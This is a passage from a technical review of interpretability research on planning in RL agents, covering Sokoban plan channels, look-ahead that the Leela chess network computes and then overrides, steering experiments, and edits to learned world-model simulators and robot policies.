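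So the same feature can be decision-relevant in some states and merely decodable in others. The test mixed the two kinds of state. If the agent channels controlled every walking step and no pushing step, a score of 53.2 percent would mean that the agent was walking 53.2 percent of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues did not report separate scores, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall this explains. The results of Bush and colleagues fit the explanation, though. Their interventions worked at least 90 percent of the time on the agent-route levels, where the agent had to walk to the boxes. They also edited many squares over many steps, which probably helped.

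### How the network builds a plan

Single channels hold the plan, so Taufeeque and colleagues could study how it develops by examining the weights between those channels. These weights form kernels, small grids that determine how activity at one square affects the squares around it. The process has five parts, which overlap in time.

1. Kernels that read the image activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
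2. Extension kernels lengthen these beginnings. If "box right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, and a backward kernel does the same to the left. Weaker kernels add turns, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.
3. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop the route from growing through them.
4. If a route hits a wall, the extension kernels carry the negative value back along it. This erases the last few squares and lets another route grow.
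5. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so the strongest direction wins.

The extension kernels encode where a push will take a box, and the negative values encode that boxes can't enter walls. Both are part of an implicit world model. Much of that model is in the weights, where a probe trained on activations would not find it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these parts. In one level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network's route then passed through the wall. They repeated this in 512 levels, at moments when a route was fading next to a negative square. The change kept the route from fading in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes, such as suppressing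 competing directions. In another level, they removed the kernels between "box down" and "box right", and two competing routes stayed active instead of one.

The mechanism also implies that the network chooses whichever route it finishes first, without comparing lengths, even though training penalizes every step. Short routes usually win because they are finished sooner. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

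Researchers disagree about whether this process is a search, meaning that the network generates several plans and chooses the one with the highest value. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that it isn't, because its probes found no values attached to individual plans. The later paper argues that the path activations work somewhat like values, since strong routes displace weak ones. The second view has better evidence, but these "values" mostly reflect how quickly a route connects rather than how much reward it would bring.

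### How many networks

Most of these results come from two DRC networks, one trained by each team. Bush and colleagues also found plans they could decode and edit in two DRC networks of other shapes and in a ResNet, an image network that stores nothing between moves. They have only preliminary results for another game, a small version of Pac-Man. Other researchers have found signs of look-ahead in a network that plays chess.

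Taufeeque and colleagues labeled the channels of one network by hand, then trained four more from different random starting weights and labeled their channels automatically. All four had short- and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most had the pattern of competing directions. This shows that training reliably produces the structure. But they ran the ablation and the channel edits only on the first network, so the evidence that the structure controls behavior comes from that network alone.

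### Levels unlike the training data

Bush and colleagues decoded the network's plan in several kinds of altered level. With five or six boxes instead of four, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets. It did so even when the agent was missing from the board, although it sometimes lost the plan after many steps. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network changed the route. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of the five levels shown and stayed the same in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

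These examples show that the process of forming plans carries over to unfamiliar boards. Bush and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these levels, so it is unclear how well the decoded plan predicts the agent's moves there. On levels of the usual size, the probe in the 2024 study could predict at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance, but it was trained on levels from the same difficult set.

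The last part of the DRC network accepts only boards of the training size, 10 by 10 including the outer walls. To test the agent on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part in 2024 with simple probes that predict the next action. The probes matched the original network's choice 77.9 percent of the time. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger. It also solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15, but none that were 16 by 16 or larger, however long it had to think.

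The later study found that this happened because the activation weakened as a route grew, and the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the stored activations by a constant. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 level that it had failed before. The constant is 1.4 in the main text, but according to the appendix, 1.2 solved the 40-by-40 level, and at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while other activations changed chaotically.

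The constant matters so much because its effect compounds with each extension. Suppose, as a simplification, that each extension multiplies the activation by 0.8. After 15 squares, only 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5 percent, is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the factor to 0.96, which leaves 54 percent. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so activity grows as it spreads, even on wrong routes. The real network limits how large its activations can get, but there is probably still a trade-off between losing activity over long routes and amplifying it on wrong ones.

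The repair supports the diagnosis, though not perfectly. Taufeeque and colleagues found that strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well than strengthening all the kernels that update the stored activations. If fading routes were the whole problem, strengthening the path channels' kernels should have been enough.

Neither study tried to predict the failure, which is a separate task from repairing it. The 2024 study discovered by trial that the network failed at 16 by 16, and the explanation came later. To predict the failure, researchers would have had to measure how quickly routes fade on small boards, calculate the length at which they disappear, and, before running the agent, name the levels it would fail. The mechanism makes such a calculation possible.

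Predicting which route the agent will choose is harder still. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changes the plan it chooses, for no reason they could find.

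## Look-ahead that a chess network computes and then overrides

In Sokoban, editing the decoded plan usually changed what the agent did. A chess network also represents moves it could make later. But in thousands of positions, it finds the winning line partway through its computation and then plays a different move.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Most of the experiments below use only its policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a position in a single pass, without searching. The network is a 15-layer transformer that processes the 64 squares the way a language model processes words. Each square has its own activations, and attention heads move information between squares. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where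 it lands, called the target square. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that this layout makes some learned features easier to interpret, because researchers can see which squares activate them.

A chess network could choose good moves by recognizing patterns on the current board, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. It could also look ahead, working out later moves and using them to choose the next one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network Leela looks ahead in puzzles with a single winning line. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. The researchers kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not.

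### Altered boards that only the strong network reacts to

To patch activations, Jenner and colleagues used an altered version of each puzzle's board. They ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. Patching has no effect if the patched component computes the same thing on both boards, so the choice of altered board determines which mechanism patching can reveal.

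If the alteration adds an enemy pawn that attacks the first move's target square, the first move gets worse for a reason that is obvious on the current board, so patching would mostly pick out components that respond to attacked squares. If the alteration instead moves a distant piece so that the rook's checkmate no longer works, the first move no longer wins, but the simple patterns around it hardly change. Patching would then pick out components that depend on the later move.

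Jenner and colleagues used the small network to find alterations of the second kind. For each puzzle, they tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the best move to below 10 percent but barely affected the small network's, then chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

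This procedure excludes only patterns that the small network has learned. That network has 390,000 parameters and Leela has 109 million, so Leela may well recognize subtler patterns that are not look-ahead. The locations of the effects on the board are stronger evidence for look-ahead.

### The square of a move two turns away

Jenner and colleagues found that patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, had an average effect of 0.55.

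The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a fall of 1.88 divides the odds by e^1.88, or about 6.6. For a move with a probability of 50 percent, the patch would reduce the odds from 1 to 1 to 1 to 6.6, a probability of 13 percent. A fall of 0.55 would leave the same move at 37 percent. A move that starts at 90 percent has odds of 9 to 1, and dividing them by 6.6 leaves 58 percent, so it would still be Leela's first choice. The average fall measures how strongly the information affects the best move's probability, but not how often it changes Leela's choice.

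Information about the third move also has to reach the first move's target square, and one attention head in layer 12 often carries it there. A head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set the entry linking the target squares of the first and third moves to zero. This lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

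Other heads follow how particular pieces move. A "rook head", for example, links squares a rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move and stopped them from carrying information out of that move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles with longer lines. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect, which suggests that the network uses the matching heads to work out what the piece would do on its new square.

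A probe could also find the third move. It compared the activations h at the first move's target square t with those at each candidate square y, using the score

(U·h_y)·(V·h_t),

where U and V are learned matrices. After layer 12, the highest score picked out the third move's target square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for probes trained on a network with random weights.

These averages come mostly from puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Such puzzles make up 83 percent of the total. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles, where zeroing the single attention entry did less than zeroing the other 4,095.

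### What patching misses about the opponent's reply

Look-ahead should also involve the opponent's replies, which *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined in the same network using longer sequences of moves. Probes could decode the opponent's moves, but when a reply landed on a square that no other move in the sequence used, patching that square had no significant direct effect.

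This could be another case of information that is decodable but unused, or the measure may be unable to detect its use. Jenner and colleagues point out that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the player's first move worse. If Leela no longer represented a strong defense, it might rate the first move just as highly or higher, so the log odds of that move would not fall. Most of the replies were also obvious. To test whether Leela uses them, researchers would need to find positions in which the reply determines which first move is best, and then replace one reply with another.

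Cruz found a more specific effect in positions where Leela was split between two good first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as expected if Leela were comparing the two lines. Cruz could also decode some information about the seventh move, though with low accuracy. Cruz leaves open whether these results reflect planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

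Different components mattered for different types of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the first two moves landed on one square and the third on another, especially if the line ended in checkmate. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a related result in Maia, a chess network with an adjustable skill level. At higher skill settings, the layers that matter for knight forks (attacks on two pieces at once) lie deeper in the network.

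### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, so their results could not show whether Leela ever looks ahead correctly but still gets the answer wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for such failures with the logit lens, a method that converts activations from the middle of a network into a prediction. Each layer adds its contribution to the activations it receives. To apply the lens at a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and let the network's usual output stage compute move probabilities.

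The table follows one puzzle in which Black can force checkmate, starting with a queen capture on f1. Leela instead retreats the queen to c8. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, and the ratings come from a tournament in which each layer competed as a separate player, using the lens's top choice as its move.

| Layer | Playing strength (Elo) | Probability of the winning capture | Probability of the retreat |
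|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 609 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 993 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1082 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| 12 | 1356 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 1670 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (output) | 2268 | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The steady rise in playing strength suggests that the lens's readings are meaningful. But the lens zero-ablates the later layers, so it shows what the output stage would do if they contributed nothing. The network did not select the capture at layer 12 and then switch to another move.

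A correct move in the middle of the network isn't necessarily a sign of look-ahead either. In this puzzle, the winning capture was already the top move at layer 0, and three other queen captures had nearly all the remaining probability. Early layers tend to favor captures, and the correct move in this puzzle happened to be a capture.

### The forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required Leela to assign more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier moves were played, so Leela could finish the winning line if someone else played the first move. The same kind of forgetting appeared in other Leela networks of various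 sizes.

The correct move ranked first at layer 13 in 44 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In 63 percent, it ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the next step, a feed-forward step that processes each square separately, moved it out of first place. In 87 percent, the winning line involved a sacrifice. Leela usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments to check whether look-ahead still operated in these puzzles. Patching can still lower the correct move's log odds, because Leela gives that move some probability. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and probes found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching this square had a larger effect than 95 percent of patches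 to random squares. It was present in 86 percent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test this way.

Look-ahead can be present without being the reason the correct move ranks first. To test whether it was the reason, the researchers took the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at layer 13, and cut the attention entry in layer 12. The correct move lost first place in 29.9 percent of cases, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut the head's other 4,095 entries instead. Also cutting the matching entry in a second head, which partly backs up the first, raised the figure to 44.4 percent. These are minimum estimates, because information may also take other routes. They show that many of the forgotten solutions depended on look-ahead, but not that most of the 8,648 did.

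Leela also has a value output, which estimates the chances of winning. It gave forgotten positions a 21.6 percent chance on average, compared with 63.0 percent for solved ones, so the network as a whole did not rate the forgotten positions as won. After the correct move was played, the estimate rose to 75.6 percent. The low first estimate may reflect the moves Leela is likely to play. Averaging the value output's estimates for the positions after each move, weighted by how likely Leela is to play that move, gives 23.0 percent.

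### Influencing a move without deciding it

In the puzzle with the queen, cutting the attention entry in layer 12 lowered the probability of the winning capture from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. This fall of 1.79 in log odds, which would take a move from 50 to 14 percent, is a large causal effect by the standard of the earlier experiments. But the retreat to c8 was already far more probable than the capture, and the cut only made the capture less likely.

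As a simplification, we can treat the capture's log odds as a sum. The entry contributes about 1.8 and everything else contributes −4.6, which gives −2.8, or a probability of about 6 percent. Removing the entry shows how much it contributes, but Leela's choice of move depends on the total. The entry would have to contribute 4.6 to give the capture an even chance.

A component can therefore causally affect an output without determining the action. Patching and ablation studies often report changes in log odds because these are sensitive to small effects, including effects too small to change what the agent does. To find out whether a component determines the action, researchers also have to count how often the action changes. In the puzzle with the queen, the information about the third move is decodable and influences the output, but it is not decision-relevant because removing it leaves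 the action the same.

The Sokoban agent's movement channels stopped affecting its moves during a push. In the chess puzzle, the look-ahead information still reaches the output, but something else outweighs it there.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the opposing influence was a preference for safe moves. To measure it, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, that score features of a position such as king safety and threats. If a move m changes a score by Δc(m) and the network plays it with probability π(m), the network's preference for that feature is

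Σ π(m)·Δc(m).

They calculated this at every layer for 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games. In late layers, the preference shifted from threatening the opponent to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then found the direction at each layer that would most increase a given preference in the final output, averaged over the ordinary positions, and steered along or against it. The best setting, chosen using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, reduced the weight Leela put on countering the opponent's threats. With this setting, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles that were not in the general set.

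The steering could have worked for reasons unrelated to safe play. Sandmann and colleagues tested several:

- **Any disturbance might help.** They tried 50 random directions, choosing the best strength for each in the same way. The best safety-related directions did substantially better.
- **The best setting might be a lucky pick.** They repeatedly chose a setting on half of the general puzzles and tested it on the other half. In all 200 repetitions, the winner was a safety-related direction.
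- **Steering might just favor forceful moves.** The first move was a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Directions for chess features that distinguish such moves did tend to work better, but three of the four safety-related directions worked better than this relationship predicts.
- **The training objective might favor the safe move.** Leela's policy learns to match how often a search visits each move. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1 percent of visits went to the correct move on average. These positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, training would have favored the solution.

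The third alternative is the hardest to dismiss. On the general puzzles, Leela with the same steering solved 62.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4 percent of puzzles that no layer had solved. Overall, it solved 519 new puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. By these figures, roughly 240 of the 519 were puzzles in which the lens had found no solution to recover. In some of these, the correct move may have been a close second at an intermediate layer. But steering probably also makes Leela more willing to play forceful moves in general, which helps on puzzles. A better test would use positions in which a sacrifice looks tempting but loses.

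The evidence that something in the last layer suppresses correct moves is stronger. Steering as early as layer 2 worked nearly as well as the best late setting. In the forgotten puzzles that this early steering recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds still came from the final layer. It is less certain that "safety" is the right name for what that layer adds, because Stockfish's formulas only approximate whatever Leela represents.

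Removing the last layer would not be a good remedy, because that layer raises Leela's rating by about 600 points. It moved the right answer into first place in about 5,500 puzzles and out of first place in about 3,800, the forgotten puzzles.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar conflict in a newer Leela network. They used a different method, decomposing the network's layers into sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. In one position where White could give checkmate in one move, the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 percent. When they ablated a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability rose to 90.6 percent. Removing the pawn from the board had nearly the same effect, although the pawn seems irrelevant to the checkmate. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network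 gave too much weight to defense. This is only one position, but it shows that a feature seemingly unrelated to the winning line can keep the network from choosing it.

### The full engine, and predicting the failures

When Leela plays with search, the policy network's probabilities determine which moves it examines first. On forgotten puzzles, the engine played the right move 53.7 percent of the time when it searched 8 positions and 97.8 percent when it searched 800. With probabilities read from layer 13 instead of the output, it reached 75.3 percent with 8 positions. A small change in a move's probability can therefore matter to the full engine even if another move stays on top, because the search may reach the right move sooner. So look-ahead that doesn't change the decision when the agent is the network alone can still change it when the agent is the whole engine.

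The look-ahead experiments alone would not have predicted which puzzles Leela forgets. All three kinds of evidence look similar in solved and forgotten puzzles, although the effects are somewhat smaller in the forgotten ones. To predict a failure, researchers would have to measure both the look-ahead and the influence opposing it in the same position, and Sandmann and colleagues have not worked out how the network implements that influence. For now, a sacrifice in the solution is a useful clue, and anyone who knows the solution can check for one without looking inside the network. In the general set, 57 percent of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of solved ones.

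## World models trained as separate simulators

The networks described so far have implicit world models. Other agents have a separately trained simulator as an explicit world model, but researchers still have to find out which of the simulator's features affect the agent's actions.

Dreamer is a family of such agents. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes how one version, DreamerV3, works. Its simulator has a latent state with two parts, a memory h and a code z for the current observation x. At each step:

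1. A recurrent network updates the memory from the previous state and the previous action a, so that h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
2. An encoder computes z_t from h_t and the new observation x_t.
3. Another network predicts z_t from h_t alone, without the observation.
4. Further networks use h_t and z_t to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation itself.

The third step lets the simulator run without the real environment by feeding its own predictions of z back into the memory. The policy network, or actor, learns to choose actions from h and z by training on these imagined trajectories. When the agent acts in the real environment, the actor still receives h and z, but z comes from the encoder.

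Some agents with a simulator connect the two modules differently. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) introduced IRIS, which turns each video frame into a few discrete tokens and trains a transformer to predict the next ones. IRIS's policy takes an image as input, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. The transformer affects the policy by generating the images the policy trains on. After training, editing the transformer's activations does not directly affect the next action.

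### What the simulator has to store

Training a simulator to reconstruct observations favors storing any information that helps predict them. In a building with red and blue doors, Dreamer's simulator would reduce its training loss by storing each door's color, even if color never affected the reward.

MuZero, the game-playing system that searches through possible futures, doesn't train its simulator to reconstruct observations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists its three training targets: the reward, the value (the total reward still to come), and the output of the search, which the policy learns to match. A theory called value equivalence describes what such a simulator needs to get right. For a policy π and a function v that gives the value of each state, the expected value of a state s is

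E[r + γ·v(s′)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts the future. Two simulators are value-equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they agree on this number for every state and every combination from the two sets.

Suppose half the doors in an environment are locked, and half are red and half blue, with color unrelated to whether a door is locked. If an unlocked door is worth 1 and a locked one 0, the next door is worth 0.5 on average. A simulator that locks half the doors but makes them all blue also gives 0.5, so it is equivalent to the real environment for this value function. If red doors are instead worth 1 and blue ones 0, the correct average is still 0.5, but the simulator gives 0. As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer simulators remain equivalent to the real environment.

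*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a smoothness assumption, that minimizing a version of MuZero's loss also minimizes a value-equivalence loss for the policy that collected the data. That guarantee doesn't extend to other policies, and *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's simulator generalizes poorly to unseen policies. This affects the full agent less because its learned policy steers the search toward actions for which the simulator is more accurate.

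The training objective gives a reasonable guess about what a simulator stores, but MuZero's objective only allows the simulator to drop the color of the doors, without requiring it to. *CausalDreamer* (2026) sorts a simulator's latent state into four groups, based on whether the agent can control a feature and whether the feature is relevant to reward. When only the background of a scene changed, most of the resulting change in the latent state was in the reward-irrelevant groups. Planning also improved in altered versions of familiar tasks, but in entirely new environments it was not meaningfully better than acting at random.

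A latent feature can therefore matter by changing what the simulator predicts or what the actor does. Editing the door's color in Dreamer's latent state might change the predicted image but not the action, while editing a small warning light might change only a few predicted pixels but reverse the action. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the same point about whole latent states, arguing that one good enough for prediction may lack distinctions needed for control.

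### Two Atari simulators

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined the simulators of IRIS and DIAMOND, both trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. DIAMOND generates each frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang trained ridge probes on 10,000 frames per game. The table gives the probes' best Breakout scores as R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse.

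| Feature | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence about the simulators, because a linear probe can read both from the raw image. The results for the ball are more informative, but probes on the part of IRIS that turns frames into tokens already reached 0.83 for its horizontal position, so the transformer that predicts the future added only 0.02. In Pong, where the picture is simpler, the probes for the ball reached 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

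Zhang then pushed the activations in layer 5 of IRIS along the probes' directions during Breakout and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the token predictions before and after the push. The divergence grew with the strength of the push, α, with a correlation of about 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these features.

This is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. For small pushes, KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to α² along almost any direction that has some effect. If the strengths are evenly spaced from zero, the correlation between α and α² is about 0.97, so a meaningless direction could produce an equally high correlation. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. The effects were small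 too. At the strongest push shown, the divergence was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. For a prediction with two equally likely outcomes, this would mean one outcome's probability rising from 50 percent to about 53 percent for the ball and 63 percent for the paddle.

Zhang did not test a policy, but the results give some reason to expect that a policy would depend on different features than the world model's predictions do. Someone playing Breakout has to follow the ball, but pushing along the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as pushing along the ball directions, and the most important token covered the score and some bricks.

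*The Objective Decides* (2026) studies models of physical systems such as pendulums and circuits, and reports a similar gap between what probes can decode and what a simulator uses.

### Why an edit has to last

A change in the simulator's next output may also disappear a step later. Suppose a simulator stores an object's velocity twice, and uses one copy to output the current velocity and the other to compute the next state. Changing the first copy from 1 to 2 changes the output velocity to 2, but the object still moves by 1, and at the next step the simulator outputs 1 again. Such an edit would hardly affect the imagined trajectories that Dreamer's actor learns from.

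Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, therefore required one edit to carry a prediction through 12 further steps. Their simulator, a recurrent network with a 192-number state, predicts the motion of two discs that bounce around a box and sometimes collide. They first confirmed that it predicted the right future when shown a disc with an altered velocity. Without this check, a failed edit could mean that the simulator didn't know the physics.

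In 1,024 cases, they then compared the simulator's state after the altered observation with its state after the original one, and extracted the directions that accounted for most of the difference. A linear formula converted a requested change in velocity into an amount to add along each direction. They edited the state this way once, then let the simulator run without further observations.

Four directions were enough, but one or two were too few. In three newly trained networks, the edited predictions met all the criteria in 87, 100 and 71 percent of cases without a collision, and in 91, 92 and 97 percent of cases with one. The 71 percent fell below the standard Liu and Chen had set in advance, but they required only two of the three networks to pass. Random edits of the same size failed in all three.

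When Liu and Chen applied the same procedure to position, the edited predictions passed the basic accuracy test in every network, but so did predictions with no edit or a random one, so passing was not evidence that the procedure worked. The test was probably too easy because the edits moved a disc by at most 0.2 in a box about 9.5 units wide, and without a collision the displacement stays that size. In contrast, a velocity change of 0.2 grows into a displacement of 0.6 over the 12 steps, which last 3 units of time.

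Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed the velocity edit after it entered the simulator. After one step, the edit had mostly moved out of the original four directions, which held only 0.8 to 13.7 percent of its squared length. A researcher who monitored only those directions would wrongly conclude that the edit had nearly vanished. Chen and Liu calculated where the simulator's update would carry the four directions. The calculated directions captured 87 to 97 percent of the edit after one step and 88 to 98 percent after twelve. Restarting the simulator with only the calculated version of the edit recovered most of the edit's effect on the predicted future. An LSTM, a different kind of recurrent network, gave similar results.

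The calculation relies on a linear approximation. It ranked the effects of small pushes almost perfectly, but when Chen and Liu used it to predict the effect of the full edit on the next eight steps, the typical error was between 19 and 116 percent of that effect. Gradient-based measures of a feature's importance may therefore be misleading for large edits.

These experiments are much stronger evidence than Zhang's that a latent edit can change a simulator's predictions as intended. But every action in them was set to zero, and neither study tested a policy.

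### A test that includes the actor

To find out whether a feature changes the action, researchers have to give the edited state to the actor, as they could in an agent like Dreamer.

1. Choose two observations that differ in one feature, such as the same door locked and unlocked. Record h and z for both, and confirm that the actor chooses differently.
2. Find the directions that carry the feature and edit only those, leaving the rest of h and z as they were. Use separately trained probes to check that the other features have not changed.
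3. Before the simulator takes another step, compare the actor's choice on the edited state with its choice on the real alternative. Run the reward and observation predictors on the same state, to see whether the simulator's predictions changed too.
4. Repeat with random directions of the same length and with edits to other features.
5. Let the episode continue and measure the return, the total reward the agent collects.

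In the real environment, the next observation still shows the unaltered door, so the encoder may undo the edit. Running the actor inside the simulator avoids this, as does repeating the edit at every time step. If directions shift in Dreamer as they did in Chen and Liu's networks, a repeated edit may need new directions each time. As with the Sokoban corridors, an edit that improves the agent's performance is better evidence than one that harms it.

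Software for much of this exists. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gives separate access to a simulator's encoder, update, reward predictor and actor, and can replay an episode with edited activations. The paper demonstrates the tool on I-JEPA, an image model with no actor.

Several studies have edited agents that have no separate simulator and measured their behavior afterward. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) edited the memory of a recurrent agent that navigates to a goal. Starting the agent with a memory from late in a successful run cut its typical time from about 250 steps to 50. The benefit remained when the researchers randomized most of that memory, but disappeared when they randomized a small set of dimensions picked out by a correlation analysis. This shows that the useful information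 is in that set, but the edit replaced the dimensions as a group, so it doesn't identify a single feature.

Work on robot policies comes closer to changing one feature at a time. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) edits chosen SAE features while preserving the rest of the activation, including what the SAE fails to reconstruct, and tests the edits as the robot acts. *SteerAct* (2026) selects the one feature whose activity over time best separates successful runs from failures, and uses that feature's recent activity to decide when to steer.

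### Steering robots that predict video

A world action model is a single network that generates both future video and a robot's next movements. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of three such models and measured how often a simulated robot completed its task. They also ran tests outside the training distribution by turning the camera, moving the robot's gripper before the task began, or adding noise to the images.

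For each disturbance, they subtracted the activations on disturbed inputs from those on normal inputs and averaged the differences. They steered either by adding this average at a fixed strength or by using a feedback controller that corrected the activations based on their measured distance from a target. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Fixed strength | Feedback |
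|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA | Camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

Most averages have a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so the improvements against noise are clear in the first two models, and LingBot-VA shows no reliable improvement. Hong and colleagues had predicted this pattern by reducing the activations to three dimensions and checking how well a linear classifier could separate normal inputs from disturbed ones. The classifier separated them well in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT and poorly in LingBot-VA.

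Here a kind of probe did predict where steering would work, unlike the birth-year probes, which found directions the model didn't use. One likely reason is that the three dimensions were those along which the disturbance changed the activations most, which rules out directions along which the activations barely vary. But the comparison between models isn't entirely fair, because LingBot-VA coped better with noise to begin with and so had less room to improve. Hong and colleagues also tested LingBot-VA on groups of tasks chosen because Cosmos-Policy represented them similarly.

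The study shows that editing these activations can change what a robot achieves. It doesn't separate the two ways a feature can matter, because the same activations produce both the video and the movements, and Hong and colleagues did not report whether the predicted video also improved. The vectors also represent the difference between a normal and a disturbed input, which is less specific than a feature such as the position of a cup.

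### What a capable agent must have learned

Another approach is to infer what an agent must know from how well it behaves, without examining its activations. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well enough to a large set of changes must have learned the causal relations relevant to its objective.

Suppose an agent can't see whether a door is locked. Using the key always takes 0.25 units of time, and arriving at a locked door without it wastes 1 unit. The best policy is to use the key if the chance that the door is locked exceeds 0.25. A researcher can use the agent's choices to work out p, the probability that a door is locked at night. The researcher tells the agent that it is night and that someone has unlocked the door with probability q, so the chance that it is still locked is (1 − q)·p. If the agent stops using the key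 when q reaches 2/3, then p/3 = 0.25, so p is 0.75. If it stops at q = 1/2 in the daytime, doors are locked half the time then. The agent's policy therefore reflects the causal relation that night makes locked doors more common.

The general proof also looks for the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches. It makes these assumptions:

- The agent makes a decision that doesn't alter the parts of the environment its objective depends on.
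- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves.
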